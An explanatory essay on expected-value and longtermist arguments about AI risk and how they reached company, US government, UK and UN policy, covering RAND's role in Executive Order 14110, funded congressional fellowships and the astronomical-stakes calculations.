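# How decision-theoretic arguments about AI enter company and government strategy

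## Expected value, decision rules and the institutions involved

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and economists have used it to argue about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have asked how much effort should go into preventing an AI catastrophe, how long to wait before switching on a very capable system, and whether a careful developer should build a dangerous technology because a careless one otherwise would. Much of this work began in a few Oxford offices and on internet forums. Some of this reasoning now appears in company charters and safety policies, parliamentary reports, and government department publications.

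An academic argument about AI rarely enters company or government strategy unchanged. It rests on assumptions about which people count, what the probabilities are and which actions are available, and its author usually states them. A policy document is short, has several drafters and must work for readers who do not share the drafters' philosophy, so it keeps some of these assumptions and omits others. Anyone who relies on the policy needs to know which ones were omitted and whether the loss matters. Sometimes it does not matter, because the drafters have discarded a premise that the conclusion never needed or added a safeguard that the original lacked.

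### Weighing a chance against a certainty

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town has an old dam with a 1% chance of bursting and killing 1,000 people if it is left alone. Dismantling it removes the danger, but 5 workers will certainly die. Leaving the dam has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, and dismantling it has an expected loss of 5. Judged by expected value, the town should dismantle the dam, even though there is a 99% chance that leaving it would kill nobody.

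An act can be the right choice even if it will probably look like a mistake afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth +100, partial relief +90 and death −100, B and C each have an expected value of 0, while A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would work better.

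The result of the dam calculation is easy to overturn, for example by changing the probability of a burst. The two options break even at 0.5%. If the chance is only 0.1%, leaving the dam alone results in 1 expected death, and the town should leave it. An engineer's estimate of "somewhere between 0.1% and 1%" doesn't settle the choice, because the break-even point falls within that range.

How the town measures value matters as much. Counting lives gives every death the same weight. Suppose the town counts years of life instead, and the 1,000 people below the dam are elderly, with 8 years left each, while the 5 workers have 60. Leaving the dam now loses 80 expected years and dismantling it loses 300, so the recommendation changes to leaving it. The town might also hold that losing 1,000 people at once, and the community with them, is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, which would count in favour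 of dismantling. Decision theory allows this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, an outcome with twice the welfare need not get twice the score, so a cautious chooser can still maximise an expected score.

Whoever lists the options also has a large influence on the result. Suppose the engineers could reinforce the dam, which would take 1 life but bring the chance of a burst down to 0.1%. The expected loss is 1 from the work plus 1 from the remaining risk, or 2 in total. This beats both of the original choices, though nobody has revised a probability or a value. Similarly, adding "build it later" to a choice between building a powerful AI now and never building it can change the result considerably.

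The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* adopts the economist Frank Knight's distinction between choices under risk, where the probabilities are given, as in a lottery, and choices under uncertainty, where people must consult their own beliefs. A mountaineer with good weather statistics, for example, must still judge how far they apply to the summit today. Decisions about machines more capable than any human lie well towards the uncertain end, because there are no records of earlier cases. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, accepts this and treats probability as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In that sense, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a lion lives in it, even if it is empty.

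The most troublesome feature of expected-value arithmetic is that a large enough loss can outweigh any probability above zero, however small. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 billion lives is an expected loss of 10,000, which is 2,000 times the certain loss of 5. Some philosophers accept this result, and others take it as evidence that the formula fails at the extremes. A rule against ever accepting a tiny chance of disaster for a small gain would not solve the problem, because people accept such chances constantly. Many would say they would not take any risk of death for $10, yet they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

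### Thought experiments, models and rules

Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone destroys all the history that would have followed. The comparison is a good test of what someone believes about future generations because it isolates that question, leaving out probability by treating each outcome as certain.

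That also limits its use as a guide to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that principles drawn from cases of certainty are often hard to extend to uncertain ones. For example, the principle that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person doesn't settle whether it is wrong to do something with a minuscule risk of killing one. Someone can agree with Parfit entirely and still not know how much a government should pay to cut the chance of the worse war from 2% to 1%.

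*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a 2024 model by the growth economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. Citing a running time from the model without stating the assumption about how people value income therefore misrepresents Jones's result.

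A scope condition is an assumption or restriction that limits where an author claims a result holds. Bostrom sets one at the start of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. In a preface to the forum version, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Such conditions are easy to leave out of a summary because the conclusion is still a complete sentence without them.

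A decision rule states what an organisation will do if given conditions hold. For example, a company may commit that if tests show a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. The drafters have to settle questions that a modeller can ignore: who runs the test, what counts as failing it, who may grant an exception, and what happens if a competitor releases a similar model anyway. They also have to write the rule in terms of things that staff can observe, which excludes the probability of human extinction.

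A policy can depart from the expected-value formula and still be faithful to the theory behind it. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which is what makes an act correct, from a decision procedure, which is how an agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits the terms to R. Eugene Bales, writing in 1971. Someone might think expected value is the correct criterion and still advise a company never to calculate it in the week before a product launch, when everyone involved wants the risk estimate to be low. A fixed limit set months earlier may lead to decisions with higher expected value. The lack of a calculation in a safety policy is therefore only weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

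The opposite error is to treat a suggestion as binding. Bostrom proposed "maxipok", maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, but called it a rule of thumb at best. An institution that wrote maxipok into its statutes would go well beyond what he proposed.

### Whose lives count, and how far ahead

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition does a good deal of work. Bostrom lists four classes:

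- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out early.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches the technological level it could have reached.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there, in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later destroys them for good.

He regards all four as comparably serious. On this account, a stable world regime that permanently blocked technical progress would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

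American law is narrower. The US Code, which the government publishes on govinfo, defines "existential risk" as only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The wording comes from a 2022 act of Congress, which also defined a separate "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously set back civilisation worldwide (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). A permanent world tyranny might count as a global catastrophic risk, but it would no longer be classed with extinction. The statute is wider than Bostrom's definition in one respect. If our descendants altered themselves into a new species, a literal reading of the statute would count that as human extinction, but Bostrom would not consider it a catastrophe because he uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth.

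Congress did gain something by the change, because officials can recognise extinction without first agreeing on what humanity's potential is. A department that has to produce a risk assessment would struggle to get that agreement. Public debate has moved the same way. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found writers on both sides using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" without saying whether the terms differed in meaning. Since most of those writers meant extinction, the paper proposes reserving "existential" mainly for that.

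How bad extinction would be depends on whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. In the dam example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 lives at stake belong to present residents and 900 to descendants who will never be born if the residents drown. The expected loss from leaving the dam is still 10 lives on an impersonal view, so the town should dismantle it, but only 1 on a person-affecting view, so the town should leave it. The town could therefore be divided over what to do even if the engineers agreed about everything.

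The person-affecting and impersonal views both have uncomfortable implications. Parfit imagined a woman who can conceive a child now, whose life will be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. Most people think she has a reason to wait. But because her choice determines which child exists, the children's welfare gives her no such reason on a strict person-affecting view. The impersonal view does give her a reason to wait, but it also implies that a large enough number of possible people can outweigh almost any sacrifice by those already alive.

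Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism makes it the overriding priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Thorstad and Barrett, eds., 2025) collects arguments for and against longtermism. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) defend the strong version and think it holds even if the long term begins only a century from now. Their case does not rest entirely on an impersonal view. Someone who cares about making lives good, but not about making more good lives, may not consider extinction a great loss. That person still has reason to care how AI systems treat whoever is around, because those systems could hold power over human affairs for a very long time.

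The usual argument for longtermism supports a narrower claim than its admirers and critics tend to suppose. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume its premises are correct and find that they support a claim about a few decision-makers (philanthropists, people choosing careers, some policymakers) and a few dangerous technologies. Acting on that claim may require less than 2% of world output. The expansive version holds that the far future dominates nearly every choice, and would still do so after humanity had committed more than half of world output to it. This version needs further arguments, which they judge much more speculative. They add in a footnote that even the basic thesis concerns the value of actions and does not settle what anyone ought to do. A ministry that cites longtermism as a reason for a duty is therefore relying on an additional premise.

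### Who made the arguments and who took them up

Two Oxford centres, both now closed, produced much of this literature. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018, concentrated on philosophy, economics and psychology. Growth economists supplied several of the models, and some had ties to Oxford, including Jones, who was a research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute. Online forums, especially LessWrong, served as a fast and tough form of peer review. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* soon drew comments there questioning its focus on existing people.

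The institutions that take up these arguments are more varied. AI companies can encounter them directly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described Bostrom's timing paper to the readers of his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*). Congress put existential risk into law, and the Department of Homeland Security then had to assess it. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the Future of Humanity Institute advised both the British Parliament and the United Nations, and researchers at the Global Priorities Institute made a submission on the UN's interim report about governing AI. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charts American income per head to 2050 under several scenarios. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible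 AI futures*, one line falls to zero and is labeled "extinction".

These contacts vary widely in how much they prove. Advice to a parliament may go unread, and an economist can draw a line to zero without having read any philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute's farewell notice lists leading AI labs and government agencies among those now pursuing its topics. But the institute was judging its own legacy, and labs and agencies can take up a topic without adopting the arguments about it.

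### A short chronology

- **2003:** Bostrom publishes "Astronomical Waste".
- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens.
- **2013:** The journal *Global Policy* prints Bostrom's paper on existential risk. Stuart Armstrong, Carl Shulman and Bostrom publish a model of an AI race.
- **2014:** Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears.
- **2015:** A group of technologists and investors founds OpenAI.
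- **2018:** The Global Priorities Institute opens, and OpenAI publishes its charter.
- **2020:** Toby Ord publishes *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk.
- **2022:** Congress passes the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.
- **2023:** Anthropic publishes the first version of its safety policy.
- **2024:** The Future of Humanity Institute closes in April. Homeland Security publishes its first assessment in the autumn.
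- **2025:** The Dallas Fed publishes its scenarios in June, and the Global Priorities Institute closes in July.
- **2026:** Bostrom releases his paper on the timing of superintelligence.

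## How to tell that an argument has moved, and the routes it takes

Executive orders and company charters rarely cite moral philosophers. To find out whether a philosophical argument has reached one, a reader has to compare the texts, then look into who wrote the policy and what they had read. The evidence comes in three grades:

- **Documented use:** the document cites the academic source, or reproduces its distinctive figure or wording.
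- **Traceable influence:** the document gives the same reasoning as the source, and there is evidence that its authors had met that source.
- **Resemblance:** the document reaches a similar conclusion, but nobody has shown a link to the source.

In the earlier example of the town with the old dam, suppose a philosopher publishes the calculation and the council votes a year later to dismantle the dam. If the council's minutes contain the philosopher's break-even figure of 0.5%, that is documented use. If the minutes show the council weighing 10 expected deaths against 5, and the mayor went to the philosopher's lecture, that is traceable influence. If the minutes record only the vote, that is resemblance, even if the mayor knows the philosopher personally, because the mayor may want the dam removed to protect the salmon.

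A personal connection doesn't raise the grade unless the document also contains the argument's reasoning. This strict test will miss some influence, because an official can accept an argument in private and give other reasons in public. A grade of "resemblance" therefore doesn't rule out influence. Each grade applies to a single argument, since a document can copy a number from a source without drawing on its author's ethics.

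### Why agreement proves little

Most of the conclusions that philosophers reached about AI could also be reached from older ways of thinking. Households pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because a fire would ruin them. A government that reasoned this way would spend money to guard against an unlikely AI disaster without considering people not yet born. Governments had also endorsed precaution before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Companies have long rushed products out for fear that a competitor would release one first, so a laboratory could do the same with AI without drawing on decision theory.

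The heavy restrictions that the Biden administration placed on semiconductor exports in October 2022 show how hard it is to separate these motives. According to Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, published the following May, public documents contain evidence that longtermists were key players in the decision, which many commentators credited to protectionists and opponents of China. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank an AI catastrophe among the worst dangers. As the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* points out, they tend to favour export controls, and so do national security hawks. The hawks' reasons would have been enough by themselves to persuade an official, so an official's support for the controls is very weak evidence of which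 reasons moved that official.

### Books and their readers

The shortest route is a founder reading a book. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. A recommendation proves that the founder knew the source, but showing that it influenced the company also requires evidence from what the company then wrote.

People also move between writing this literature and working at the companies. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) collects essays for philanthropists on the long-term future. It includes Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's defence of strong longtermism and a chapter on AI safety by Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at Anthropic.

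### From a 2007 paper to the White House

Jason Matheny is the clearest case of a researcher who carried the subject into government. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) argued that preventing an extinction event could have a high expected value even if the event was very improbable, because the loss would include all future human lives. As an example, he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing asteroid impacts large enough to wipe out humanity.

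He later directed the research agency of the American intelligence services, and then became the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in 2019. He held senior technology posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, and then took over the RAND Corporation. RAND is a research organisation that has worked for the American government since just after the Second World War and has nearly 2,000 employees, according to ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*.

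In June 2023 he testified to the House science committee. In his written testimony, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he proposed, among other things, that companies should have to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while building a model. His reasons differed greatly from those of 2007. He argued that a major AI accident could make the United States lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He also argued that safety standards had helped American aircraft, cars and medicines win customers, and that many AI firms wanted oversight because "It's good for business." He did not mention human extinction or future generations in the written testimony.

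Matheny may have changed his mind over sixteen years, or picked reasons that a congressional committee would accept. He may also have thought that the proposal didn't need the older argument. A duty to report imposes little burden, and danger to people already alive could justify it. The change of reasons still matters for anyone who adopts the policy. A member of Congress who supports reporting because it is good for business should drop it if it turns out to be bad for business, while someone who had accepted the 2007 paper's argument would keep it.

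According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny also brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the White House, where Buchanan had a leading part in the chip controls. CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly finance. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, which later lobbied to keep the controls. The newspaper presents the hiring as part of an arrangement that some call a conflict of interest. Its documents weaken the point a little, because they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month for the salary it kept paying Buchanan. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules, had answered only to the president and senior staff, and had spent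 his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI.

### Fellows in Congress

The law behind Buchanan's appointment, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, also lets nonprofits pay people to work in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology specialists this way. Open Philanthropy in effect created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows.

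In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon drew attention to the programme in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He found Horizon fellows working for the three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at RAND and CSET.

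The fellows' work is less clear than their placements. Open Philanthropy's description of the job included "drafting legislation", and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting with technology executives that September. Blumenthal's office would not tell Bordelon whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate commerce committee said a fellow there worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. None of these answers shows that a fellow worked on a particular clause of a bill.

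Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Even if a programme doesn't screen for beliefs, advertising this way will attract more applicants who already worry about catastrophe.

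By late 2025, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner, as well as some in the White House and at the conservative Heritage Foundation. One Republican host, Senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. A person close to Horizon described the fellows' views as mixed, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

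### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of the most capable models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. The best evidence of RAND's part in the order is the section's initial threshold, which applied this requirement to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until the Commerce Department set its own threshold.

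Matheny had proposed the same figure in June, and so had Jeff Alstott, a colleague who had worked with him in the White House. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said about 40 congressional staffers had seen. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND's spokesperson, it was not yet final. In September Alstott (2023) put six proposals to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He described a system at 10²⁶ operations as several times larger than any made before.

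| | Matheny, June 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Computing clusters | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10,000 advanced chips | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Main duty above the training threshold | Report the run | Secure the model and submit to independent assessment, which could delay release | Report security measures and the results of safety tests |

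RAND's own people acknowledged a part in the work. The 10²⁶ figure alone would not show this, because a drafter looking for a round number above every existing system might have chosen it without help. The week before the signing, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due from the White House. RAND later said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, while Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts.

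Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), went further and wrote to Matheny that the order captured all six of Alstott's proposals. That is too strong. Alstott wanted an outside assessment that could hold back an unsafe model, and section 4.2 asks only for reports. Some of the content also had other origins. Sella Nevo, who runs a RAND research centre, told VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that the rules on protecting model weights were already in voluntary commitments that the White House had published months before his team's report on the subject. (Weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them has the model.)

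Neither Alstott's written testimony nor Matheny's appeals to future generations. Alstott's main example is a lone attacker who uses AI to start a pandemic, "killing millions". Those deaths matter fully even on a person-affecting view. The argument affected at least one listener, Senator Mitt Romney, who said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

President Trump revoked Biden's order as a "harmful" executive action on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His own Order 14409 of 2026 included some similar tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but stops short of licensing. This suggests that officials can reach these policies without sharing the views of RAND's funders.

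### The charge of capture

Bordelon told Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that he objected to the advisers' links to an ideological movement close to the leading AI companies, not to a think tank advising a president. Those links are undisputed. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. That September, Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10.5 million on the recommendation of Luke Muehlhauser, who was on Anthropic's board in October 2023.

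Some critics think the result favours the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that few firms could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the leaders. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that rules aimed at the largest models would burden rich companies and leave start-ups alone. A threshold above every existing model does spare start-ups at first. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would eventually catch smaller firms unless officials kept raising it.

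The claim that commercial interest drives the movement is weaker. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Altman and Matheny supported it. A coordinated lobby would not usually split over its central proposal. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that even critics regard most of these people as true believers.

The money did not create Matheny's views either, since his paper on extinction came out twelve years before CSET opened. Open Philanthropy explained in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), which announces a further $2.5 million, that his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. Donors often pick people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner concedes, but this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. The most serious part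 of the charge is therefore that the money crowded out other subjects. Bordelon described think tanks that all named existential risk as the central problem, and policy experts who disagreed but would not say so on the record. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest. RAND answered that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. The dispute can't be settled because nobody knows what Congress would have discussed without the money.

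Part of this quarrel is about decision theory. Venkatasubramanian asked how likely the predicted disasters were, and Bordelon reported complaints that the evidence for them was merely philosophical. Someone who reasons by expected value would answer that a small chance of a huge loss justifies some spending even without statistics. The critics can reply that this reasoning would justify spending to prevent any catastrophe a funder can imagine, while biased and intrusive AI systems are already doing harm.

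Paid placements already existed in Washington. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, relayed reports that the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. This precedent shows that the practice is common, but it doesn't resolve former congressman David Skaggs's concern, which was that there should be full disclosure of where such fellows come from. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer stands to gain personally from the stake, but the charity now has an interest in Anthropic's success. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

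Academic work on these groups has explained their ideas better than their influence. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three camps, represented by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They examined each text's picture of the future, its values, its view of technology and the room it leaves for human choice. They concluded that such stories can narrow the policies a government considers, with the first camp pushing for central control and the second rejecting regulation. Because they used only one text per camp and did not trace laws back to their drafters, their method can show resemblance but not influence. The choice of text also matters, since the Machine Intelligence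 Research Institute wants the world to halt AI development or control it strictly, which is far more than RAND asked of Congress.

### London, Brussels and the United Nations

In Britain, the movement has published its own account of its success in a chapter of *The Long View* about the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of members of both houses. With the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year, the group reportedly attracted 75 parliamentarians, supported a bill on the well-being of future generations and pushed Parliament to set up a committee on risk assessment. These claims should be discounted somewhat, because the chapter's author helped to run the group and the book was aimed at possible donors. The House of Lords committee's eventual report is firmer evidence, because it cites a paper from a philosophy institute.

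The European Union seems to have listened to other people when it wrote its AI Act. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present-day harms with informing the act. They also cite a study of 302 responses to the draft, which found that interest groups framed the dangers of AI in quite different ways.

The UN case has the most contested origins. In 2020, world leaders asked for a plan to meet "current and future challenges", and in September 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*. It urges institutions to prepare for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats" than COVID-19 and calls for regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values. It also proposes a special envoy for future generations, a Futures Lab to study long-term risks, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, the dormant UN body that once oversaw territories on their way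 to independence.

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, was one of the outside advisers. He had urged the UN to address risks worse than the pandemic, including existential ones. Afterwards he said he had never imagined seeing so many such proposals in one UN report, which suggests that he was pleased with the plan but was an adviser rather than its author.

Lynch (2022), in *DevExplains*, collected other explanations. One UN insider told him that some contributors had drawn on Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, about an agency that defends people not yet born, but another official denied that the novel had influenced the main authors. Others pointed to the UN Charter, whose 1945 preamble promises to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". They had a motive for preferring the charter, because UN officials wanted to distance themselves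 from effective altruism. Lynch was writing weeks after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's richest supporters.

These accounts can all be partly true, because the consultation was wide. Thomas Hale, a political scientist who played a small part in it, supports the plan without relying on population ethics. He argues in *'Our Common Agenda'* that future people have no political power today, that institutions adapt slowly, and that early action is hard to organise because the problem is still uncertain.

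The drafters also considered a much nearer future than the philosophers did. *Our Common Agenda* refers to the 10.9 billion people who are expected to be born by the end of this century, and one official told Lynch that the Futures Lab would plan five to ten years ahead. The drafters also used "existential risk" loosely, at one point applying it to the ability to spread disinformation on a large scale. Member states trimmed the plan further. By the end of 2022, the United States and other powers had effectively killed the idea for the Trusteeship Council.

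In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". By then, that vocabulary was no longer confined to one movement. *With climate change now at our doors* (2024), a Club of Rome commentary on the pact, appeals to trillions of future people to demand faster action on climate and nature, and lists misaligned AI among other possible catastrophes. The Club of Rome is an environmental organisation known for the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, and its concern for future generations did not originate with Oxford philosophers.

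### Grading the cases

RAND's part in the executive order needs two grades. If the testimony counts as the source, the order is a case of documented use, because it repeats the figure and Matheny acknowledged the help. The argument about future lives rates only as resemblance, both in the order's reporting rules and in Matheny's testimony. He had published that argument himself but did not use it before Congress.

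| Case | Grade | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* and OpenAI's founders | Contact only | Public recommendations; the grade depends on what OpenAI wrote |
| Matheny's 2007 argument in his 2023 testimony | Resemblance | Same author, different reasons |
| Movement arguments in bills from offices with Horizon fellows | Resemblance | No clause traced to a fellow |
| Longtermism and the 2022 chip controls | Resemblance | Rivalry with China explains them equally well |
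| RAND's proposals in Order 14110 | Documented use | The 10²⁶ threshold and Matheny's statement |
| Philosophy-institute research in the Lords report | Documented use | A citation |
| Existential risk in *Our Common Agenda* | Traceable influence | Ord's advice and matching reasoning |
| Duties to future generations in *Our Common Agenda* | Resemblance | The UN Charter and other sources would be enough |
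| Existential risk in the Pact for the Future | Resemblance | By 2024 the phrase was in general use |

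## Astronomical stakes: the argument from the size of the future

The astronomical-stakes argument holds that tiny cuts in extinction risk outweigh almost any present benefit, because so many future lives are at stake. Bostrom gave it its best-known early form in 2003 and its most quoted number in 2013. Two other Oxford philosophers, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, rebuilt it more carefully in 2021. In its simplest form it has four premises:

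1. If humanity avoids catastrophe, it could have a vast number of descendants with lives worth living.
2. Their lives count as much as ours, even though they don't exist yet and may never exist.
3. Some of the things we can do now change the probability that they will exist.
4. Expected value is the right standard for comparing actions, including actions that will almost certainly make no difference.

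Critics have disputed all four. Some of their objections defeat the arithmetic but leave much of the practical advice intact, which matters to a government that wants to follow the advice without accepting the philosophy behind it.

### From stars to a single figure

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With 10¹³ stars and 10 billion people around each, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If minds can run on computers, the number is far higher. He supposed that engineers could draw 10⁴² operations per second from each star and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷, which would allow 10³⁸ lives every century.

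The "waste" of the title is the lives we lose with each second's delay in settling space, though Bostrom concluded that anyone adding up those lives should care far more about safety than speed. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction instead. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the term offers "astronomical stakes" as a separate name for that loss.

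In 2013 Bostrom gave a more modest estimate, without space travel or digital minds. He supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people:

- 10⁹ years × 10⁹ people = 10¹⁸ years of life
- 10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
- one millionth of one percentage point = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸
- 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

A cut in existential risk too small for anyone to measure is therefore worth at least 100 million lives. Bostrom followed this with a more extravagant version, which assumes 10⁵² future lives, a 1% chance that this estimate is right, and a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He gives the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but his inputs multiply to 10³⁰. Correcting this error, a factor of ten billion, doesn't change his conclusion, which is a little worrying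 because it means his advice depends very little on the exact numbers.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) pay more attention to the range of estimates. Their scenarios run from 10¹⁴ future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios dominate any average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives, so beliefs about the smaller futures hardly affect the total. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate, but they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ so that the case doesn't rest entirely on speculative scenarios.

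### What $100 can do

A huge future makes an action important only if the action changes the odds of reaching that future. Greaves and MacAskill test this by asking what $100 can buy. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, so $100 saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The table gives their estimates for three ways of protecting the far future, in lives (or the equivalent) per $100.

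| | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy work | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

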